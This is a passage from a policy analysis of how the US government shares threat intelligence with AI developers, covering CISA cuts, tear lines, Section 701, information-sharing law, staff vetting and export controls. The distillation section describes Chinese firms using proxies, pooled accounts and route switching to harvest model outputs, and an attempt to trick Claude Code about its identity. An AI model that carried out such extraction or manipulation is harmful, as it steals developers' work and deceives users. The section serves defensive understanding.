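MeriTalk's *CISA Budget Request Targets Partnerships, Cuts Nearly 900 Jobs* reports that CISA's 2027 budget request would cut another 867 positions. It would eliminate 120 of the 145 positions in the division that manages voluntary partnerships with companies, the part of CISA's work an AI developer would need most. MeriTalk puts the total cut at $386 million, while ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* gives about $700 million, possibly because they measure from different starting points. Congress decides the final amount, and it had not passed a full-year 2026 budget for Homeland Security when the request was made. Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, said that staff numbers had fallen further during a departmental shutdown.

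The administration has since started rebuilding CISA's workforce. In June 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said CISA probably needed about 600 more people. In September about 250 prospective employees were waiting for security clearances. On 25 November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more in the coming months, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. According to figures from a congressional hearing six days earlier, the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer people than in January 2025. Even if CISA makes all the planned hires and nobody else leaves, it will still be several hundred people short of its January 2025 size.

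It's less clear how much help companies have lost. The people dismissed included members of CISA's red teams, who test an organisation's defences by attacking it as a hacker would. A former senior official said that with "hundreds of less people, we are undoubtedly doing less". That is very likely true, but it doesn't show which companies went without a scan or a warning. In August 2026 five Democratic lawmakers asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, to find out, and wrote that little was known about the effect on services. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA began its own review of its services in October, scheduled to last a year.

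CISA may also be losing influence over AI policy. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the White House had left CISA out of public discussions of the task force. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

### Private meetings with the government

Companies also lost the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, where operators and officials had been able to discuss weaknesses in private since 2006. A federal law on advisory committees normally requires officials who take advice from groups of outsiders to hold open meetings, but the council was exempt. Without an exemption, a bank that described an unfixed weakness might also be informing attackers. The council could not set policy, according to its charter (CISA, 2023).

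The Department of Homeland Security abolished the council in March 2025 with little explanation. Industry representatives said their sectors then stopped discussing some sensitive matters with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* adds that many operators lost the threat intelligence and support they were used to. These accounts are the clearest evidence that the 2025 changes reduced information sharing, but they come from people who wanted the council back.

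About sixteen months later, in July 2026, the department established a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), which CISA manages. It is also exempt from the law on open meetings, and will last two years unless the department renews it. Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks the old council's liability protections, which had reassured companies that what they said would not get them into trouble with regulators. Errol Weiss, security chief of the health industry's sharing centre, said the government still had to address the legal risks that stop companies from discussing sensitive incidents. The 2015 information-sharing law offers some protection, but *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap keeps it in force only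 until 11 December 2026.

ANCHOR-CI might still suit AI developers better than the old arrangement. It allows councils for official sectors and regions, and also for problems that cross sectors and industries that span several sectors. AI developers could plausibly ask for an industry council without waiting for a president to make AI the seventeenth sector. CISA would have to approve the council's members and find the staff to run it.

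## How can secret threat intelligence reach an AI developer?

An intelligence agency may learn of a break-in before the victim does, but often from a source it needs to keep secret. Rewriting the warning to hide the source removes detail, and finding someone at the company who is cleared to hear the original takes time. Electricity companies and defence contractors have regular programmes for receiving such warnings. AI developers have a few partial ones, and a Senate committee has proposed another.

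### From an intercepted message to a warning

In a hypothetical case, the NSA intercepts a message from a foreign intelligence officer to his superior. The officer reports that his team has been inside an American AI developer's network since 3 March, using the account of an engineer he names. The team has reached a server where the company prepares new versions of its model. They are sending files to a rented computer at a specific internet address and expect to have the model weights by the end of the month.

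The first delay comes before anyone considers warning the company. An analyst has to find the message among many others, translate it and understand it. When reporting it to other agencies, the analyst may have to leave out the names of Americans, including companies, to protect their privacy. FBI agents would then read about a break-in at "a US technology company" and have to ask for the name to be revealed, which officials call unmasking. Existing policy requires each intelligence agency to have a procedure for answering these requests. Section 602 of the Senate's intelligence bill would put that policy into law, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

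Officials then weigh the risk to the source. If the company suddenly closes that engineer's account, the foreign officer will wonder how it knew, especially if only a few people saw his message. He might stop using the system he wrote it on, and the NSA would lose everything else it reads there, perhaps including warnings about other companies. But if officials withhold the warning and the weights are stolen, nobody can get them back. American intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn people when they learn of a plan to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them, but this duty doesn't cover the theft of files. A 2013 presidential order told agencies to produce unclassified reports quickly when they learn of a cyber threat to a specific American target, while still protecting their sources, so officials have to use their judgement in a case like this one.

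If an agency decides to warn the company, it can write a tear line, a version of the secret report that keeps the substance but leaves out anything that would show how the agency got the information. The name comes from paper reports, where an official could tear off the part below a printed line and pass it on. An official with authority over the secret must approve the tear line.

| The secret report | A possible tear line | What this costs the company |
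|---|---|---|
| The name of the engineer whose account the intruders use | "A staff account" | It must check every account |
| Inside since 3 March | "For some time" | It must search more records, and may have deleted the oldest |
| The server that prepares new models | "Parts of your network" | It doesn't know where to look first |
| The address receiving the files | The same address | Nothing |
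| The weights by the end of the month | Left out | It doesn't know how urgent the problem is |

The address is the detail officials are most likely to release, because the agency could have learned it in several other ways, such as from a hosting company or another victim. If a commercial security firm has already published the address, officials can release it with little risk. The engineer's name is much harder to attribute to another source, because it appeared in one private message.

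The other option is to tell a cleared employee, who can hear the whole story, including the deadline, and so decide what to do first. But if nobody at the company has a clearance, the background check can take months, and even a cleared employee must go to a government building for the briefing. The employee may also be unable to use the information, because typing a classified address into the company's ordinary search tool would break the secrecy rules. Officials would have to declassify the address before anyone could search for it. A sensible compromise is to tell the head of security why the matter is urgent and give the security staff only the declassified address.

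The company must then act without saying why. If it disables only the stolen account, it may reveal that somebody read the officer's message. It could instead make all staff change their passwords and call it a routine upgrade, which protects the source but may give the intruders another day. Taking the server offline would delay the next model, and the executives who have to accept the delay may not have clearances, so they would have to trust the head of security.

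A vague warning is easier for developers to ignore, particularly if the last one led to a costly search that found nothing. A slow warning may also be useless. Some break-ins succeed within hours, so a tear line that takes a week to approve would help only against intruders who stay longer. Many spies do, because copying a large file slowly is harder to notice.

### The NSA's partnerships and CISA's playbook

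The NSA's AI Security Center seems the natural place for a developer to get such a warning, but officials describe its cooperation with AI companies in general terms, and outsiders know little about what it passes on. The agencies don't appear to have published a list of their partners under NSPM-11. They may have good reasons, since a foreign service would like to know which companies are getting help. But without a list, outsiders can't check whether the agencies met their October deadline.

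CISA's channel is more open. In January 2025, its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide on attacks against AI systems. The playbook mainly explains how a company can send information to the government. For example, a developer might find malicious code in a software library that many AI companies use. The playbook lists what to report, such as how the company noticed the problem, which systems it affects and what technical signs others could look for. CISA can then warn other companies without naming the one that reported it.

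The company can limit who sees its report by marking it with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a widely used system. Red restricts the report to its recipients, amber and green allow wider sharing, and "clear" lets anyone read it. The labels are unrelated to security clearances, and people follow them by convention because they want to keep receiving information.

Reporting under the playbook is voluntary. It would not have helped in the invented case, because the company didn't know about the break-in. But a developer that has used the playbook before will have a contact at CISA, unless that person has left.

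On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, sent agencies a memo about distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection. He said the government would share information about such attempts with American AI companies, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. According to an article in Lawfare, the plan was unlikely to frighten China's AI companies. The article also notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each reported distillation in February, two months before the memo. Anthropic had counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

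### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published their own findings in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote that since at least late 2024 these companies had taken billions of tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) from American models in millions of requests. The agencies judged that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

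According to the advisory, the companies got access through a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", which pass on requests and hide that they come from China. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When an American company blocked one route, their software switched to another. They also tested the quality of the answers to check whether the American company had started tampering with them. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

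The agencies asked American AI companies to do three things:

1. Detect suspicious requests, accounts and patterns of use.
2. Subtly change the answers given to suspected distillers, so that they are less useful for training.
3. Share information with other model developers, cloud providers and resellers of access to models.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of the warning signs, such as an account that runs day and night or a new subscription that immediately reaches its usage limit. These signs are useful to a cloud provider or a smaller developer, but the largest developers probably knew most of them already, because they come from the kind of records that developers keep. The advisory is also public, so the six companies can read it and could easily program their accounts to take breaks.

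The second request is the riskiest for honest customers. Developers could give suspected accounts less detailed reasoning, or pass their questions to a weaker model without telling them. A university team mistaken for a distiller would get worse answers and might publish wrong results about the model. Blocking an account is easier for a distiller to notice, but an honest customer would notice too and could complain.

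The third request makes the most sense. When a rival spreads its queries over five providers, each sees only a fifth of the campaign, and none may see enough to act. By comparing records, the providers could find the same payment card or odd question at all five. But they are competitors, and their customers' questions may be private, so they have legal reasons to hesitate to share records.

The evidence in the advisory is harder to assess. The agencies listed the American models that each company copied but didn't say how they knew. Some details are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, though OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. They also said that this data went into DeepSeek's R1, which they dated to early 2025. DeepSeek has since updated its models, which might explain the link between GPT-5 and R1 but not the dates. The list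 for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and use. The developers' own records still support the main charge, but these slips suggest that somebody compiled the lists in a hurry. They also make it harder to accept the claim about the Chinese government, for which the agencies gave no public evidence.

Secret intelligence probably supplied that claim, because a developer can't see from its own records what officials in Beijing know. "Awareness" is a much weaker charge than giving orders. A government could know what its companies are doing just by reading the accusations against them.

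China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day as groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* reports that the ministry also accused the security agencies of intervening in ordinary business on behalf of private companies. AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions, and mentions no reply from MiniMax or StepFun.

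The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the agencies themselves call it a legitimate technique. But the American developers block access from China and forbid rivals from copying their closed models, whereas the ministry said that China's open-source models are open to companies everywhere. In Xinhua's account, the spokesperson did not answer the specific charge about hidden proxies and shared subscriptions.

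### Section 701 of the Senate's intelligence bill

The Senate Intelligence Committee wants to give the NSA a regular way to share secrets with AI companies. Section 701 of its bill for fiscal year 2027 would require the agency's director to set up a pilot programme within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The AI Security Center would run the pilot for three years. At least 90 days before it ends, the director would report to the congressional intelligence committees on how well it worked and whether to continue it.

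The committee defines five kinds of threat information, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

| Kind of information | Example |
|---|---|
| Foreign adversaries' misuse of American AI | A foreign army uses a chatbot to help design a weapon |
| Break-ins and threats to the supply chain | Signs that someone has altered a developer's training data |
| Secret or fraudulent access to take technology | Distillation through false accounts |
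| Sabotage | A plan to make a model less reliable |
| Observations from companies and researchers | A report of strange code in a shared software library |

The list fits hacking and distillation better than the recruitment of insiders. A worker hired under a false name gains access by fraud, so the third kind on the list would cover him. An engineer who describes a training method over dinner hasn't accessed any system. The NSA could perhaps still warn the engineer's employer, because the pilot also covers "intelligence", which is broader and includes information about foreign spying. But the information must still concern the exploitation of access to American AI systems.

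The NSA could share intelligence with one company or with several at once. It would have to write procedures for lowering the classification of what it shares, and the committee suggests tear lines, separate summaries, classified annexes and the use of cleared employees. This is the most practical part of the section, because if officials agree in advance that they may always release a hostile address but never the date of a message, an analyst doesn't have to argue about it during an intrusion. However, the section sets no time limit for a warning and no budget.

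A company could use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or reduce malicious foreign activity against American AI systems. It could not decide what to build next based on a warning about a Chinese rival's plans. Without the NSA's permission, it could share the intelligence only with intelligence agencies and other eligible companies. It would therefore need permission to share it with CISA, which isn't an intelligence agency, or with an outside firm hired to remove the intruders, unless that firm was also eligible. Read strictly, these limits could slow a response, so the NSA should grant standing permissions.

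The director may not choose participants in a way that gives one eligible company a competitive advantage over another, or a better chance of winning government contracts. He also may not exclude an eligible company because of its political views or those of its staff. The ban on favouritism covers who may take part, and doesn't seem to require the NSA to send every warning to every participant, which would make little sense if only one company had an intruder.

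Eligibility is the main weakness. A participant must develop, deploy or operate AI models or the infrastructure they depend on, and must also provide those services to an intelligence agency or the Department of Defense. A developer that sells only to the public would not qualify, however valuable its model weights are. But a small defence contractor that operates a simple prediction program for the Army might qualify, because the committee defines an AI model very broadly. The director could set further criteria, such as relevance to national security, to exclude such a contractor, but could not use them to admit a company that the definition leaves out.

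Anthropic, for example, has lost its military contracts, so it would qualify for the pilot only if it still served an intelligence agency. The ban on political exclusion wouldn't necessarily help, because it protects only companies that are already eligible. Officials who ended a company's contracts because they disliked its views would also remove it from the pilot without breaking the ban.

The committee's August report says the pilot is for "frontier" AI developers, meaning those with the most advanced models, and doesn't mention that they must have a government customer. Perhaps the committee assumed that all leading developers had one. If so, deleting that requirement, the last condition in the definition, would fix the problem. The definition also requires a participant to be "a United States citizen", an odd term for a company. The committee presumably meant American companies and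 should change the wording to say that.

Section 701 was still a proposal in late November 2026, and there is no sign that either house has passed or changed it. The annual defence act, which could carry it into law, has also stalled. Riley reports in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* that the House passed its version by 216 to 212 on 22 July. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier.

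### Protection from lawsuits

A developer may worry that if it shares records with the government or other companies, customers will sue for breach of privacy, regulators will punish it for weak security, or prosecutors will treat meetings with competitors as collusion. Congress passed the 2015 information-sharing law to reduce these fears.

The law lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures for cyber security. Indicators include hostile addresses, malicious software and descriptions of how an attack works. Courts must dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing indicators or defensive measures in the way the law prescribes. Competitors may exchange them without breaking antitrust law. The public can't obtain them through freedom-of-information requests, and sharing a trade secret doesn't end its legal protection. Regulators generally can't use what a company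 shares to take action against it. Sharing is voluntary, and a company that receives a warning has no new duty to act on it.

A company that shares information with the government normally gets immunity from lawsuits only if it uses the system run by the Department of Homeland Security. It may also write directly to the NSA or the FBI, and most of the other protections then apply, but the immunity generally does not. Section 701 would exempt what a company tells the government from freedom-of-information requests and preserve trade secrets, but it wouldn't add immunity from lawsuits. A careful company lawyer might therefore advise first telling CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, even though the NSA knows more about foreign spies.

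The law also excludes any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". The advisory says that the six Chinese companies broke the American developers' terms of use, partly by sharing subscriptions. Their use of hidden proxies and false identities probably makes the campaigns more than a breach of terms, but this is legally uncertain. Competing developers that follow the agencies' advice and compare records on distillation may therefore have less legal protection than if they were comparing records on a hack.

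The law fits insiders even less well. It covers methods that trick a user into unknowingly letting an attacker in, such as a fake login page, whereas an engineer who sells files does so knowingly. A developer that named an engineer to its competitors when he had only behaved suspiciously could be sued for defamation, and the law might not protect it.

The law's future is also uncertain. It was due to expire on 30 September 2025 and has lapsed twice since, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the first time during that autumn's government shutdown. It now runs until 11 December under a temporary funding law, which was signed on 2 September 2026 according to Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026).

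The House's defence bill would extend CISA 2015, the cyber threat information-sharing law, through 2035, add a definition of AI, and require the government to maintain a way of sharing threat indicators in real time. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep this part of the bill. Under short extensions, a company is unlikely to build a permanent sharing system, because the law may end in three months. The IT Nerd's *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (2026) quotes Doc McConnell of Finite State, a security company, calling such extensions "counterproductive".

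If the law lapses again, sharing will remain legal and companies will keep their protection for what they shared before the lapse, but they will have to rely on older laws for anything new. Nobody seems to have published a careful comparison of sharing before, during and after the two earlier lapses, which could show how much the protections matter. The industry's warnings are plausible, but they come from companies that would benefit from immunity.

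### Does sharing work?

One of the clearest successes resembles the invented case. In 2023, the FBI said it had found Chinese hackers in the network of a large American transport hub by searching intelligence gathered from foreign targets. The FBI told the operator which parts of the network the hackers had reached and helped repair the damage. The warning was specific and apparently arrived in time. But the FBI told this story while asking Congress to renew the surveillance power it had used, so it had reason to choose its best example.

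The NSA has also shared its discoveries with technology companies. In January 2020 Microsoft fixed a serious Windows flaw that the agency had found. The flaw would have let an attacker disguise malicious software as a trusted program. Microsoft didn't need to know how the NSA had found it, because its engineers could test the flaw themselves. A fact about a spy is much harder to share, because the company usually can't check it.

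Automated sharing has a worse record. Under the 2015 law, CISA runs a system in which computers exchange indicators without a person reading them first. The Inspector General of Homeland Security reported in 2022 that most indicators came with too little context for recipients to act on. A company can't tell from an address alone whether it belongs to a foreign intelligence service or to someone sending spam. In 2024 the Inspector General reported that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, and the number of participants by more than half. One federal agency caused much of the fall in indicators when it stopped contributing over security concerns. The volume seems to have recovered in 2024, mostly through a few large contributors.

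These numbers measure how much is shared, and a system could share fewer indicators and still be more useful if the remaining ones were better. The complaint about context is more damaging. Officials remove context when they write a tear line, so sending tear lines faster would not solve the problem by itself. The lack of context is also a reason to have at least one cleared person at each developer, who can say which of a hundred addresses to check first.

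Secret intelligence also misses some attacks. In December 2020 the cybersecurity company FireEye announced that hackers had broken into its network. Its investigation uncovered a Russian operation that had got into several federal agencies and about a hundred companies through updates to SolarWinds software. The NSA had apparently not noticed. If FireEye had kept quiet to protect its reputation, the Russians might have stayed in those networks much longer. An AI developer could likewise be the first to see an attack that also affects its competitors and the government.

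The known successes show that secret intelligence can reach a company in useful form, but not how often it does. A fair test would compare companies that received warnings with similar ones that didn't, and would count the warnings that officials decided not to send. Agencies don't publish the data for either.

### Privacy objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil liberties groups opposed the 2015 law as a surveillance measure. They feared that companies would hand over customers' personal information and that the government would use it for purposes unrelated to hacking. In their view, the law's immunity makes this worse, because customers may be unable to sue a company that shared their data carelessly.

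Supporters point to the limits in the law. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat, but it has little reason to remove a detail if it is unsure. Agencies may use what they receive only for listed purposes, though several of these go beyond defending networks, such as investigating identity theft and trade secret theft, and preventing serious economic harm.

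These objections apply more strongly to AI developers. The evidence of an ordinary hack is usually an address or a piece of malicious software, but the evidence of distillation may be the questions users ask. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and an investigator looking for distillers could collect many such conversations from innocent users. Developers can reduce this danger by sharing payment details and patterns of use first, and the text of questions only from accounts that already look fraudulent. Section 701 would require the NSA to consult the civil liberties officer of the Director of National Intelligence, and it would not authorise any new collection on Americans. But unlike the 2015 law, it would not require companies to remove unrelated personal information.

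The FBI's warning to the transport hub raises a different objection, about searching without a judge's approval. The agency had collected the messages under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government target foreigners abroad without an individual warrant, and agents then searched them for information about an American victim. Critics want a judge to approve such searches because the messages can include Americans' private conversations. The FBI replies that a victim would hardly object to a search meant to protect it, and that waiting for a judge could let the hackers escape. A developer could answer the objection by consenting in advance to searches for its name and network addresses without a court order, but an engineer whose messages turned up in the results would not have consented.

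## What checks can be made on foreign staff, and by whom?

A foreign engineer at an American AI developer may face four checks: the employer's background check, visa screening, export licensing and a security clearance. Different people decide each one, for different purposes, and the employer rarely learns what the government found. None of the government checks is designed to assess whether someone can be trusted with a private company's model weights.

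| Check | Who decides | Records searched | What the employer learns | When it is repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's own | The company | Courts, past employers, universities, sanctions lists, public sources | Whatever its investigators may lawfully collect | As company policy and employment law allow |
| Visa | State Department and Homeland Security | Watch lists, fingerprints, past applications, sometimes intelligence files | Whether the person may come and work | At a new visa or extension; the government can also recheck in between |
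| Export licence | Commerce Department, which consults other departments | The person's CV, the job, the technology, agency files | Approval, refusal or conditions | When the licence expires or the work changes |
| Clearance | A federal agency | Finances, police records, foreign contacts, interviews, intelligence files | Whether the person is eligible | Continuously, through automated record checks |

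These checks could affect much of the industry. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 came from another country or studied in one. That figure includes naturalised citizens, who need neither a visa nor an export licence, so those two checks would cover a smaller group.

### What the employer can find out

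A developer can confirm an applicant's degrees and former jobs, search court records and sanctions lists, and read what the applicant has published. Specialist firms also search foreign company registers. A search of Chinese registers in late 2023 might have revealed the company that Linwei Ding founded while working at Google.

All employers must confirm that new staff are allowed to work in the United States. They can use E-Verify, a government system that compares an employee's details with Social Security and immigration records. The check shows only whether those details match someone with permission to work, so a North Korean worker using an American's stolen identity may pass.

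### Why a company cannot simply ask the FBI or the CIA

The FBI keeps a national database of arrests and convictions, but it can generally search the database for a private employer only if a federal or state law authorises the check for that kind of job. Such laws cover some bank staff, school staff and nuclear plant workers, for example. No federal law appears to authorise these checks for AI developers.

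Files on foreign intelligence services would be more useful than arrest records, but they are harder to get. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids agencies to disclose their records on a citizen or permanent resident without that person's written consent. Even with consent, the agency would have no duty to search its files for the company. It would also have good reason to refuse, because even a yes or no can reveal a secret. If a foreign service sent ten applicants to a developer and the developer rejected two without explanation, the service might work out which of its agents the Americans had discovered.

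Congress also barred the CIA from having police powers or "internal security functions" when it created the agency in 1947. Checking a private company's job applicants in California comes close to such a function. Section 308 of the Senate's intelligence bill would place the same limit on the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The Director is one of the four officials whom Trump told, in NSPM-11, to develop partnerships that may include help with vetting. He could probably still share intelligence, but it would be safer to leave the checks to the FBI or the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency.

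The FBI may still warn a company on its own initiative, but the company can't demand a warning about an employee or assume that silence means there is nothing to worry about.

### Visa screening

A State Department officer at an embassy or consulate decides whether to issue a visa. The officer checks the applicant's name, fingerprints and photograph against government records, and can ask Washington for a deeper check if the applicant works with sensitive technology. Intelligence agencies may then search their own files. The officer must refuse the visa if there are reasonable grounds to believe the applicant is coming to break the export laws.

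For the main skilled-work visas, the employer must first file a petition with Homeland Security and state whether the worker will need an export licence to do the job. The employer learns whether the petition and visa are approved but doesn't see any intelligence about the worker. A visa is weak evidence that someone is trustworthy, because the officer may simply have found no reason to refuse it.

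Visa checks also often come too early, because many researchers first arrive as students, years before they have access to anything a foreign state would want to steal. If a student then takes a job without leaving the country, Homeland Security can change his status without a new visa interview. Someone who becomes a permanent resident no longer needs a visa. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recorder, had lived in the United States for 15 years.

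The Senate committee is worried about how much help the visa system gets from intelligence agencies. It directed the Government Accountability Office to audit the intelligence unit that supports the National Vetting Center, which helps check visa applicants. The audit is to cover student and research visas for Chinese citizens but not work visas, though some of the students will later apply for jobs at AI developers.

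### Clearances and non-citizens

A security clearance involves the most thorough check. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about his finances, foreign contacts, travel and past conduct. Investigators verify the answers and may interview people who know him. An agency then weighs the results against published guidelines, including those on foreign influence and debt. The employer normally learns the decision but doesn't receive the file.

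Under an executive order that President Clinton signed in 1995, only American citizens are eligible for a clearance, which excludes green card holders. However, an agency with a compelling reason may grant a limited access authorisation to a non-citizen with special expertise. The person may see information only for a specific project, and only if the United States could release it to their own government. Investigators must also be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. Contractors' staff with this authorisation may not see information classified above Secret.

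A British chip designer might qualify for this exception, but a Chinese citizen almost certainly would not, because the United States shares very little classified information with China and American investigators can't freely question his former neighbours there. Neither could get a clearance just to handle commercial model weights, since those aren't classified.

The Senate committee favours faster clearance decisions for leading AI companies and researchers, or "one-time read-ins", which give permission to hear particular secret information. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) similarly found that clearance procedures were too slow for bringing outside AI experts into the government during a crisis. Faster clearances would help a developer's American security staff receive warnings, but would do little to check its foreign engineers.

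### A Chinese engineer joins a training team

Suppose Chen, a Chinese citizen with a work visa, is about to join a team that trains a developer's models in California. Giving her controlled technology would be a deemed export to China, so the company has to answer several questions before she starts.

1. Do the rules count Chen as a foreign person? They do, because she has only a temporary visa. They would not if she were a permanent resident or had asylum or refugee status.
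2. Will she receive controlled technology? The company must compare her work with the Commerce Department's control list. Published research is generally exempt. The list does include some technology for making advanced chips and high-performance computers.
3. Does that technology need a licence for a Chinese citizen? It depends on the entry, because Commerce has left deemed exports out of some of its chip controls. Exceptions for citizens of partner countries would not help Chen.
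4. If she needs a licence, can the company keep her away from the controlled work until Commerce decides? It must do so, but she can start on the rest of her job.

Each licence application covers one person and includes a CV, which officials use to assess the risk that the person will pass the technology on. They may approve the application on condition that the company follows a technology control plan, a written set of rules about who may see what. According to Just Security, Commerce expects the plan to have management's support and to cover physical and computer security, staff screening, training and regular self-evaluation.

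AI models make this harder because they can produce controlled information that is not stored in any file. If Chen tests whether an unreleased model will give instructions for a chemical weapon, the model's answer might be controlled. Just Security therefore recommends that developers record what staff ask internal models and what the models answer. Under the separate rules for military technology, the government's policy is to deny licences for Chinese citizens, so a developer would probably have to keep Chen out of some weapons tests, but it could let her use the model for other work.

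The deemed-export rule does not cover permanent residents. Ding and Alfozan, the insiders in the two best-documented cases, were both permanent residents, so their employers would not have needed a licence to show them controlled technology. Chen's employer would also stop needing one for her on the day she received a green card, even though her character, her family in China and her access to the company's secrets would not have changed.

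### Are model weights controlled in late 2026?

No general rule now puts model weights on the control list. The Biden administration added them in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration removed them on 19 November 2026.

The 2025 entry covered the weights of models that had taken at least 10^26 computing operations to train, unless the developer had published them. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that a company would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, though the rule exempted some permanent employees from the deemed-export requirement. The rule did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or other code, so even at its strictest it protected the finished model better than the know-how behind it.

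In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) notes that the rule stayed legally in force for another eighteen months. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November regulation rescinded the rule and deleted the entry for weights. The new regulation is mostly about chips and foreign companies' remote access to them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that Commerce is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so it could still revise the regulation.

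Know-how about training AI models has no general entry of its own either. Parts of it may be controlled, for example if a document about training also explains how to design a listed computer. Chen's employer would probably not need a licence for most of what she would learn about training a commercial chatbot.

### The June 2026 letters

Commerce can also control a product by writing to one company. On 12 June 2026, it wrote to Anthropic that the company needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

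On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with selected organisations and their foreign employees, from the requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his department had assessed the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands and found the safeguards adequate. The article doesn't mention any check of individual employees. On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

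The order's legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had also advised that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the order's withdrawal on 30 June may have left the court little to decide.

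According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. A developer therefore can't assume that foreign staff who may use a model today will be allowed to use the next one. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish technical criteria for the models it is concerned about. Companies would then at least know in advance whose access they need to plan for.

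### When a company may not reject foreigners

A developer might decide that the safest course is to hire only Americans. In many cases this would be illegal.

The Immigration and Nationality Act bans employers with at least four staff from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring or firing. It protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents, although residents lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship soon after they become eligible. It doesn't protect temporary visa holders such as Chen from this kind of discrimination. An employer may also hire only citizens where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

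Chen has more protection under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans larger employers from discriminating by national origin, meaning where a person or his ancestors came from. The Supreme Court decided in 1973 that a citizenship requirement doesn't automatically break this law, but an employer can't use one as a cover for rejecting a particular ethnic group. A developer that refused to consider anyone born in China would discriminate against many American citizens as well as Chen.

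Title VII's national security exception lets an employer reject or dismiss someone who does not meet a security requirement for the job, if that requirement is imposed under a government programme based on a statute or executive order. The usual example is a job that requires a clearance. The exception does not cover an employer acting only on its own fear of spies.

NSPM-11 probably doesn't trigger the exception, because it offers companies voluntary help and doesn't impose a requirement on any job. If an agency quietly advised a developer to move a Chinese-born engineer off its training team, and he sued over the move, the developer would have to justify its decision like any other employer, perhaps without being able to show the court the secret evidence. The engineer couldn't use the memorandum to challenge the agency's advice, because under a standard clause it gives nobody rights enforceable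 against the government.

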